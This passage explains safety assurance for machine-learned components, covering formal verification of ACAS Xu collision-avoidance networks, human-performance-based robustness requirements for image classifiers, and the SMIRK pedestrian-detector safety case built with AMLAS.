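A network with n units has 2^n cases to check, which is about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a notoriously hard logic problem, into a question about a ReLU network. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks were far from the worst case, and splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

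### What Reluplex proved in 2017

The times below are totals over all the networks that Reluplex settled for a property.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear" score is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same encounter: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear" is not the best advice | 42 | all proved | 8 |
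| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: "clear" is not the best advice | 42 | all proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear or weak left | 1 | refuted | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
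| 10. Distant intruder: clear | 1 | proved | 6 |

This was slow, but faster than the alternatives. On eight simpler queries with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

The counterexample to property 8 was an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. Property 2 failed for 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory and so may keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away. This explanation implies that the property was wrong. It may well have been, but a safety case should record the decision to withdraw a property and the reasons for it, since a team could dispose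 of any failed proof this way.

Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one network at five arbitrary inputs. At three, Reluplex proved that the advice stayed the same for every change up to δ = 0.1. At the other two, it found counterexamples at δ = 0.05 and proved robustness at δ = 0.025. Proof time rose steeply with δ, at one input from 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 to four hours for δ = 0.1.

### Bound propagation and larger networks

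Most of today's leading verifiers rely on bound propagation. They push the whole input range through the network, layer by layer, and compute limits that the output cannot exceed. In the two-unit example, with x from −1 to 1, each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is too loose to show that y stays below 1.5. Linear bounds do better. When b lies between −1 and 1, max(0, b) is never more than (b + 1)/2, so

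y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, so the proof needs no split. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits a unit or the input range in two and computes new bounds for each half. Graphics processors can work on many of the pieces at once in this method, called branch and bound.

Researchers compare such tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part in the previous round. The newest results are in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), which lists 13 tools. The ACAS Xu benchmark now has 186 queries, because it checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Three tools answered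 every query within the limit of 116 seconds per query, giving 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The answered queries include property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Its results on five of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
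| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Small images, short time limit | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Generated road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

The rows are not equally hard, and the CIFAR-100 benchmark's designers removed the easy queries. Still, the last row suggests that the number of inputs can matter as much as network size. The competition also has a benchmark for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

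Some of the networks can be verified because they were specially trained for it, but this training lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report a network that correctly classifies 83.5% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For 66.0% of the test images, a verifier can also prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design classifies only 57.2% correctly, which is too inaccurate for a pedestrian detector in a car, and the verifier can prove only 35.5%.

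### What a proof adds to a safety case

Unlike testing, which depends on a sample of encounters, the proof of property 3 covers every encounter within the stated ranges, including those that no simulation would ever produce. In Assurance 2.0, the proof would strongly support a claim about that property, but somebody still has to argue that the ten properties together are enough to make the aircraft safe.

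Property 3 shows how much depends on that argument, because a proof of the property is not evidence that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Two aircraft flying head-on at 980 and 960 feet per second approach each other at 1,940 feet per second, so they cover the last 1,800 feet in under a second. In that time a strong turn moves an aircraft about 20 feet sideways. If the two are at the same altitude, the network has been proved to advise a turn when turning can no longer help. The proof is still useful because it rules out a "clear of conflict" advisory, which would be badly wrong there.

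Verifiers address this by proving properties of the flight instead of the advice. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) seeks to show that the closed loop, made up of the aircraft and its networks, cannot reach an unsafe state within a given time. The ten properties are open-loop because each concerns a single run of a single network. In flight, the system issues new advice every second, and each advisory affects both the aircraft's position and which network produces the next one.

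Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted the closed-loop proof under generous assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation left. Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings that the networks receive, so that only finitely many inputs remained, and then worked backwards:

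1. They divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 small sets.
2. For each set, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on the rounded states there, and kept those where the advice would lead on to the unsafe set.
4. They repeated this until no states were left, or until the trail led back to an encounter that began outside the system's range of 60,760 feet.

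The search usually found such a trail in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. In the most worrying case, the aircraft was moving away from the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

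Bak and Tran did get a proof for the rounded system when they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour). The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, so this is an extreme example of the restricted operational design domain discussed in earlier sections. They had found a counterexample at 964 feet per second, just below this range.

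Some of these near collisions may be unavoidable. A slow aircraft can't always get out of the way of a fast one, and Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix one of their cases. The developers instead measured whether the system reduces near collisions across many simulated encounters. A system can do that and still cause a few that would not otherwise have happened, so the safety case has to state whether it claims fewer near collisions overall or none caused by the system. The result shows that networks can satisfy most of a sensible list of properties and still steer an aircraft into danger. It doesn't show that a finished ACAS Xu would be unsafe, because these networks were an early prototype.

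Random simulation would probably have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under their own assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch averaged 17 near collisions. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

### Proofs about real numbers, aircraft with floating-point numbers

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the computer on the aircraft uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders can therefore get different scores from the same network.

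The verifier's own calculations have the same problem. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers for speed. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots (the basic step of simplex) and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded 10^−6, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) argues that a verifier which ignores such errors gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the additions on the machine where they run, and these networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

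In an honestly trained network, rounding should change the advice only where two scores are almost equal, and an engineer can ask for a proof with a margin. The risk is greater for a company that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust. The 2020 paper recommends that developers model floating-point arithmetic correctly in both the verifier and the deployed program, or use networks with quantized values, which avoid the problem. Szász and colleagues warn that covering the deployed arithmetic takes much more computation. Bak and Tran's method avoids part of the difficulty because it only runs the network, but it works only when there are few enough inputs to enumerate. Researchers are still working on the general case, for instance in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

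Verifiers also contain bugs. At VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winner made one such error, and Agate made 955, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, which came second, made none, although its developers had the AI programming tool Claude Code write it in two months. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They also include queries with known answers, and in the longer term they want every tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it. Katz and colleagues had the same plan in 2017. Until such checking becomes routine, a safety case that relies on a proof also relies on the verifier, and a bug in the verifier is a defeater that the safety case should address.

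### Why pixels are harder

Ranges for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network can describe a head-on encounter, but ranges around the pixel values of a photograph describe only that photograph with slightly different colours. If a pedestrian in the photograph takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change too much to stay within the ranges. Wider ranges would also include images that show no pedestrian. A verifier can prove that a detector is locally robust at each image in a test set, but the proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of those images and do not show that the test set resembles conditions on the road.

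The image benchmarks at VNN-COMP cover only small neighbourhoods. One allows for camera movement, which is more realistic for a vehicle than changing each pixel separately, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre. Another tests whether at least one box from a cut-down object detector, run on images of 52 by 52 pixels, still finds the same object after a small perturbation.

The best reply so far is to generate the images. In the benchmark of road images, one network takes a distance and four numbers that represent the surroundings, and generates an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The combined network has five inputs, like ACAS Xu, and a verifier can check that the estimate stays close to the requested distance throughout a small range. Engineers can then describe the input set in words, such as "a vehicle about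 20 metres ahead".

The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. The generator is a learned component, and nobody has proved that it can produce, for example, an image of a man in a dark coat at dusk. The developers would have to support that claim by comparing its images with real ones, which again means testing on a sample. Other researchers use only real images and set the range of permitted changes by measuring how much distortion people can tolerate.

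## Requirements for machine vision taken from human performance

One partial specification that Salay and Czarnecki suggested was that adding snow to an image should not change a detector's output. This can't hold for every amount of snow, because enough of it would hide a pedestrian from anyone. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limit by testing people. If a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, they require that it not affect the machine's either. This gives engineers a requirement that a program can check without defining "pedestrian", which nobody knows how to do.

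The group had started with changes that people cannot see. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) added random noise to a street photograph, using a formula from vision research to keep it too faint for a person to notice. The object detector YOLOv4 then marked a sign as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the clean photograph. A detector's output should not change when people cannot see a difference. By 2022 the group had moved on to changes that people notice but that do not stop them from recognizing what is in the image.

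### Measuring how much an image has changed

The amount of brightness that a program adds is a poor guide to how much harder an image becomes to read. Brightening a dark photograph can help, while brightening a pale one by the same amount can wash out the objects in it. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the effect on the image, using two existing formulas that predict how people judge image quality. The Visual Signal-to-Noise Ratio (VSNR) is infinite when a change is invisible. Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) is 1 for a perfect copy, falls towards 0 as the image loses information, and exceeds 1 if the change improves the image. The visual change Δv between an original x and an altered image x′ is then

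Δv(x, x′) = 0, if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

On a poster of the same name, Hu, Marsso and colleagues illustrate the numbers with artificial frost. At 0.005 the change is minimal, at 0.71 they still consider it reasonable, and at 0.96 people can no longer recognise the object.

Other testers use simpler limits or none. *TigAug* (2025) requires a traffic-light detector to give the same output whatever weather the tester adds to the image, so in principle a detector could fail on an image in which no driver could see the light. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) uses a fixed limit on pixel differences, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 25 steps out of 255. Brightening a whole photograph by 30 steps would exceed this limit, although most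 people would still have no trouble seeing what the photograph shows.

The visual-change measure suits changes that fade an image or add noise to it, such as blur and shifts in brightness or contrast, but not changes in geometry, such as a tilted camera. In 2020 Hu and colleagues had also asked how to write requirements for a pedestrian who changes clothes, or for a shadow that covers part of an object. The measure covers neither case, so it does not help with the man in the dark coat.

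### The two requirements

Hu and colleagues call the first requirement correctness-preservation. A classifier f must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals, as long as the visual change stays within a range that people tolerate:

m(f, f\*, altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(f, f\*, original images)

Here m is a measure of performance, such as accuracy, f\* supplies the true labels, and t_c is the end of the tolerated range.

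The second requirement, prediction-preservation, is that the classifier must keep its answers:

s(f, image pairs with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(f, image pairs with Δv ≤ ε)

For a classifier, s is the share of pairs in which the original and altered images get the same answer. The right-hand side uses the least altered images, those changed by at most ε, because s is always 1 for unaltered images and even a tiny change may lower it. The formula does not contain f\*, so engineers can check it on unlabelled road footage. Correctness-preservation requires true labels, which are costly to obtain.

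In a small example from the 2022 paper, ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels one of three photographs correctly. It also labels two of six brightened versions correctly, so its accuracy stays at one third and it satisfies correctness-preservation. But it fails prediction-preservation because it keeps its original answer on only five of the six, compared with all three of the least brightened versions.

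The two requirements catch different faults. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in clean images and 90 of the same 100 in frosty ones, but misses a different ten each time. Its accuracy is the same, but its answers for 20 pedestrians have changed. A detector can also keep all its answers even if many are wrong. Both formulas compare a classifier with itself, so a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies them, as it did the earlier partial specifications. A safety case would still need a separate claim about the error rate on clean images.

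### Choosing the changes and testing people

Hu and colleagues used *CV-HAZOP*, a checklist of computer vision hazards that Zendel and colleagues published in 2015, to decide which changes matter for safety. HAZOP stands for hazard and operability analysis, a standard procedure in safety engineering. Each entry names a part of the vision process (light source, medium, object, observer or algorithm), one of its properties, and a way that property can go wrong. Entry 1018, for instance, concerns the camera's focus, and a program can imitate poor focus by blurring an image.

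Hu and colleagues kept 954 of the 1,470 entries, removing those about the algorithm, the number of observers and time because altering a single image cannot represent them. They examined 50 image transformations from two software collections and found that 45 matched an entry. Of these, 31 could produce a continuous range of strengths. They kept one transformation for each checklist entry, which left eight. An assessor can follow this selection step by step, but eight transformations can represent only a small part of the 954 hazards.

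About 2,000 people took part in the experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then chose between "car" and "not a car". The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For each transformation, the researchers prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and had five people judge every image, which gave 80,000 judgements in all. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment with four transformations on the low-resolution photographs of CIFAR-10.

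They estimated the tolerated range for frost as follows:

1. They computed the visual change for each pair and sorted the pairs into bands of equal width between 0 and 1.
2. In each band they measured how accurate people were on the frosted images, and how often their answers matched those for the originals. They smoothed the results into curves.
3. With a statistical test, they looked for the first band in which accuracy was significantly lower than on the originals. It ended at 0.84, which became t_c.
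4. They did the same for matching answers, with the least frosted 5% of pairs as the baseline, and got 0.91 for t_p.

The frost requirements therefore say that a classifier's accuracy must not fall while the visual change is at most 0.84, and that the share of answers it keeps must not fall while the change is at most 0.91. The full set of limits was:

| Change | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
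|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Shifted colours (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

These figures are less exact than two decimal places suggest. For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86, but the table gives 0.87 for both. The two limits for contrast on ImageNet, 0.77 and 0.28, are surprisingly far apart, possibly because the baseline for matching answers uses only about 50 pairs of images. A range also ends where the drop becomes statistically significant, so a smaller experiment would tend to produce a wider range and a stricter requirement.

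Hu and colleagues tested whether the ranges would hold for new photographs by estimating the curves again from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images. The curves agreed with those from the full data, but this is weak evidence because the full data include both subsets. The limits do not apply to a different kind of image, as the two columns for frost show, and Hu and colleagues do not claim that they do. A carmaker would need to collect human data for its own cameras and roads, but the viewing time is short, at 1,000 seconds per transformation.

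### Results for 13 classifiers

None of the 13 image classifiers satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. These are the frost results for four of them, two on each set of photographs:

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, frost | Answers kept, required | Answers kept, frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resnext101_a+d (ImageNet) | 99.74% | 99.54% | 99.6% | 99.62% |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 99.57% | 99.07% | 99.2% | 99.11% |
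| Augmix_WRN (CIFAR-10) | 99.55% | 97.65% | 99.8% | 97.58% |
| RLAT (CIFAR-10) | 99.48% | 94.14% | 98.6% | 94.30% |

The accuracies are high because the task has only two answers, so the error rates are more informative. Frost that people can see through roughly doubled ResNet50's error rate, from 0.43% to 0.93%, and multiplied RLAT's by eleven.

The result that no classifier passed is partly due to the test. To pass, a classifier must satisfy

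Δm + 1.645σ ≤ 0

where Δm is the drop in accuracy and σ is the uncertainty in that drop. For ResNet50 with Gaussian noise, the drop was 0.45 percentage points and σ was 0.61 points. With that much uncertainty, ResNet50 would have had to be a full percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. Its accuracy on clean images was already 99.5%, so it had no room to improve that much. The researchers had tested it on batches of 50 images, and larger batches would reduce σ. On ImageNet, then, the results mainly show that the classifiers were not proved good enough. Several even kept slightly more answers than required. The failures on CIFAR-10 are harder to dismiss, because accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 8 points.

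Hu and colleagues also compared their rankings with those from ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, the standard benchmarks for corrupted images, which apply each corruption at five preset strengths. For JPEG compression, the CIFAR-10 benchmark ranked the classifier RLATAugMixNoJSD second of seven. It also came second on correctness-preservation but last on prediction-preservation, because it kept only 93.7% of its answers. A test of accuracy alone would not have revealed this. RLAT came first on the same benchmark and fifth on correctness-preservation. The paper's text ranks RLAT last, but its results table shows it first on prediction-preservation.

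The rank changes on ImageNet are less convincing. With Gaussian noise, resnext101_a+d fell from first place on the benchmark to fifth of six on prediction-preservation, but it trailed the leaders by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Whether human performance is a safe standard

A requirement based on human performance permits fewer human mistakes in a machine than one might expect, because the human data only determine how far the range extends. Within the range, the machine has to match its own accuracy on clean images, even if people do worse.

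Requirements taken from human performance do not cover images in which people cannot recognise anything. If frost obscures a camera's view this badly, the car still has to respond, as a sensible driver would by slowing down or clearing the windscreen. Engineers need a separate requirement for such cases, either for another sensor that still works or for a safe way to stop.

Hu and colleagues limited viewing time to 200 milliseconds to make the comparison between people and machines fair, since a longer look gives the brain time for further processing. This is reasonable for comparing vision, but a driver can look at a doubtful shape for longer. If a longer look helps people recognise cars through heavier frost, the experiment set the limit for frost too low, and the requirement is too lenient. The researchers were more concerned that the requirement might seem too hard for machines.

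In 2020 they described human performance as a baseline for the minimum that a component should do, and they do not claim that matching it is enough. In their slides for a later paper, *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023), they quote the psychologist Chaz Firestone's view that a trustworthy model "should at least reach human performance". A classifier that fails the requirements is therefore suspect, but one that passes is not necessarily safe. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed where such evidence could fit in a safety case. It extends AMLAS, a University of York method for building the safety case of a learned component, which they found did not sufficiently address changes such as frost or dimmer light. The extension, AMLAS-r, adds an argument that performance stays "reasonably unaffected" by such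 changes.

### From labelling photographs to driving

Deciding whether a photograph contains a car is much simpler than driving. A car also has to know where each object is. DecompoVision extends the method to object detection by splitting the task into finding an object and then naming it:

precision of detection = precision of finding × precision of naming what was found

The researchers collect human data and set separate requirements for finding objects and naming them. They prove that a detector that satisfies both requirements also satisfies the one for detection as a whole, although the reverse may not be true. Splitting the task can expose differences that an overall score hides. Two detectors had the same average precision of 0.39 at detecting people, but they satisfied the two requirements to different degrees. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first scored 0.77 for finding people and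 0.84 for naming them, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. An engineer who can confirm detections with another sensor might prefer the second detector because it finds more people. The same approach works for segmentation, in which the model also outlines each object, and reusing the human data there can cut experiment time by a third.

The evidence is narrower for detection than for classification. *Download DecompoVision*, the instructions for running the code, lists only frost and brightness as the transformations in the paper.

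Neither version covers combinations of image changes. A windscreen can be frosty at dusk, and the separate limits for frost and brightness do not determine how much people can tolerate when the two occur together. Measuring that would require repeating the experiment with both changes applied, and the number of combinations grows quickly as more types of change are added.

Removing time from the checklist may be more serious. Frost on a camera, like the coat in the earlier example, can hide a person in several consecutive images. Two detectors with the same accuracy on single photographs could differ greatly in how long they fail to detect a person, and neither requirement would measure that difference.

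### Newer vision models

The 2022 requirements average over the whole tolerated range, so good results with light frost can partly make up for bad ones with heavy frost. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, instead drew a curve of accuracy against visual change, from no change to complete distortion, for people and for each of 21 networks. They used 14 kinds of corruption, 16 categories of object and 7,718 participants. Their index of how closely a network matches people is

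1 − (average human lead over the network) / (average human accuracy)

The lead counts as zero wherever the network does better, so strength in one part of the range cannot hide weakness in another.

No network matched human accuracy over the whole range of visual change, and the gap was widest for blur. With Gaussian noise, three of the 21 networks were at least as consistent as people at every level, and the same three were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85, where human performance drops sharply. Shen and colleagues also confirmed that preset corruption strengths leave parts of the range untested. For frost, ImageNet-C covered only 43.6% of the range, while their own test images covered all of it.

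In 2022 Hu and colleagues left open whether training on suitably altered images would let a classifier meet their requirements. Shen and colleagues later retrained a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 such images. Its index rose from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost and from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur. These were large improvements, but the model still performed well below people.

Vision models have since been trained on huge collections of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that these collections already contain blurred, noisy and compressed photographs, so a good score on the older benchmarks may only mean that a model has seen those corruptions before. They designed six artificial distortions that a model is unlikely to have seen, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 students on them. The best models matched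 or outperformed the best students. Shen and colleagues tested older models on different distortions, so this result does not contradict theirs, but it weakens any general claim that people recognise corrupted images better than models do.

For a car, it hardly matters whether a model handles frost because it generalises well or because it was trained on a million frosty photographs, but the difference matters in conditions that nobody thought to photograph. As models come to outperform people, a requirement that covers only the conditions people can handle becomes easier to meet, and engineers would have to base the limit on what the car needs to detect.

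Several studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, support the choice to test more than accuracy. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes these models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain so many of them. It concentrates on noise, blur and snow, which affect the models more. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines how a model distributes probability over possible answers and argues that the same change in accuracy can reflect different changes in reliability. Mild corruption sometimes even raises accuracy. A model whose accuracy rose would pass correctness-preservation, and an engineer would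 need a requirement such as prediction-preservation to notice that its answers had changed.

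## SMIRK, a complete open safety case for a pedestrian detector

Hardly any complete safety case for a learned component in a car was public, so researchers had few examples of how the parts of a case, such as a requirement based on human vision, fit together. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) supplied one. In a two-year project, Swedish researchers and engineers built an emergency-braking system called SMIRK and wrote a safety case for its pedestrian detector. The code, images and safety case are all public, and *SMIRK* (Socha, Borg and Henriksson) offers the system to other researchers for testing their methods.

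SMIRK runs only in the ESI Pro-SiVIC simulator. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, prohibits its use in real vehicles. The safety case is complete only for the learned component. RISE assumes that the rest of the development process complies with ISO 26262 and gives no assurance for the third-party software the team used.

### How SMIRK decides whether to brake

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, running through open green fields. The day is clear, the sun is overhead, the sensors are clean, and the car drives at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. SMIRK does not have to detect people who are sitting or lying on the road. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish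 the safety case, which was still a large document.

SMIRK decides in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and a program calculates how soon the car would hit it if neither changed speed or direction.
2. If that time is under 4 seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to the detector, a YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters. The detector draws a box around anything that it classifies as a pedestrian.
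3. If there is a box, a second network, called an autoencoder, checks whether the contents resemble the training images.
4. Programmed rules check that the result makes physical sense. One of them rules out pedestrians in mid-air.
5. If the object passes every check, SMIRK brakes with full force.

At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, so most of the requirements apply to pedestrians within 80 metres.

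The autoencoder is SMIRK's out-of-distribution detector. It compresses the picture in the box to 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. Because it learned to do this almost entirely on images of pedestrians, it should rebuild pedestrians well and other objects badly. SMIRK rejects the object if the mean squared difference between the original pixels x and the rebuilt pixels x′ is too large:

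(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² > 0.004

The team chose a threshold of 0.004 so that the number of rejected validation images would roughly equal the number showing a cylinder, the only unfamiliar object in the development data. Cylinders appear in 0.23% of those data, or about 64 of the 27,843 validation images. That is very little evidence for a threshold that can stop the car from braking for a person.

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed too little of the image to stand out. They then tried three ways of cropping the image, and the best was to stretch the contents of the box to the average proportions of a pedestrian. With this version the autoencoder can reject a cone, but it no longer checks the surroundings for signs that the car has left its ODD. It was also unreliable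 at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

An out-of-distribution detector makes a system safer only if the response to a rejection is safe. When SMIRK's detector, an autoencoder, rejects an input, the system does not brake and leaves the decision to the driver. The autoencoder can therefore prevent false braking, but it cannot make the car brake for someone the pedestrian detector missed. Salay and Czarnecki had suggested the opposite fallback, in which the car treats everything below a certain height as a pedestrian when detection is uncertain. SMIRK's choice is defensible in a car with an attentive driver, but a driverless car would have nobody to brake in the system's place.

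### The six stages and 34 artefacts of AMLAS

The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS grew out of reusable argument patterns for learned components that York researchers had presented a year earlier. Borg and colleagues believe they were the first people other than its developers to apply the complete method, although the developers held a workshop for them.

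AMLAS has six stages, each of which ends with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation:

| Stage | What the argument must establish | Evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | Two hazards from a workshop |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable requirements express them correctly | Six performance and four robustness requirements |
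| 3. Data | That the data are good enough for training and testing | 20 data requirements, three separate data sets |
| 4. Learning | That the model is suitable and passes the developers' own test | 139,526 test images |
| 5. Verification | That the model passes an independent test on unseen data | 208,884 test images |
| 6. Deployment | That the requirements still hold once the model is part of the system | 38 driving scenarios and a log of known errors |

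The 34 artefacts are the documents, data sets and models that these arguments refer to. Eleven are inputs: four descriptions of the system and its surroundings, a set of operational scenarios, and a template for each of the six arguments. The team produces the other 23, eight of them in the data stage. Most of those eight would have no equivalent in a traditional safety case for a programmed component.

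AMLAS starts from system safety requirements and assumes they are correct. The team derived them with the SOTIF process, which deals with functions that work as built but are not good enough. The two processes worked well together, even though the team had built a prototype before applying either.

### One requirement, from hazard to evidence

The hazard workshop identified two ways SMIRK could hurt someone. If it misses a pedestrian, the harm is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking, the harm can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The resulting safety requirement covers both hazards by stating that SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

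The stage 2 requirement for missed pedestrians is that the component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once a collision is less than 4 seconds away. No learned detector can do this every time, so the team added testable limits. For example, when the pedestrian is within 50 metres, the component may miss them in at most 7% of images.

Many of the requirements are adapted from ones that Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, helped write for a similar system. The figure of 93% accuracy within 80 metres, which accompanies the 7% limit, comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but they did not derive either number from how many collisions would be tolerable. This is probably the most serious doubt about the case, because all the later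 evidence for this hazard is that SMIRK stays within these limits.

Reviewers from the partner organisations then inspected the requirements. Each read the document alone, from an assigned point of view, before they met to compare findings. The inspection led to two more requirements, neither with a numerical limit: SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 50 metres regardless of their size, and it must do so regardless of their appearance.

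For the data, AMLAS users commonly work with four properties:

- Relevant: for SMIRK, every image must show a road from a vehicle's viewpoint and match the ODD.
- Complete: the images must include distances from 10 to 100 metres, speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, and every angle from which the camera can see an upright person.
- Balanced: the data must represent gender and age fairly, and contain images with and without pedestrians.
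- Accurate: each labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does.

Gauerhof and colleagues asked for a "sufficient" range of examples. The SMIRK team removed the word because it does not specify what the data must contain.

A table in the paper links each safety requirement to the data requirements that support it. The 7% limit depends on just one, which is that the images represent all types of pedestrian in the ODD. On a simulated road, those are the figures in the simulator's catalogue. The team used eight and ran 616 scenarios with each, varying the figure's speed, direction and distance. They then divided the figures, along with five simple shapes that stand for harmless objects, among three data sets:

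| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

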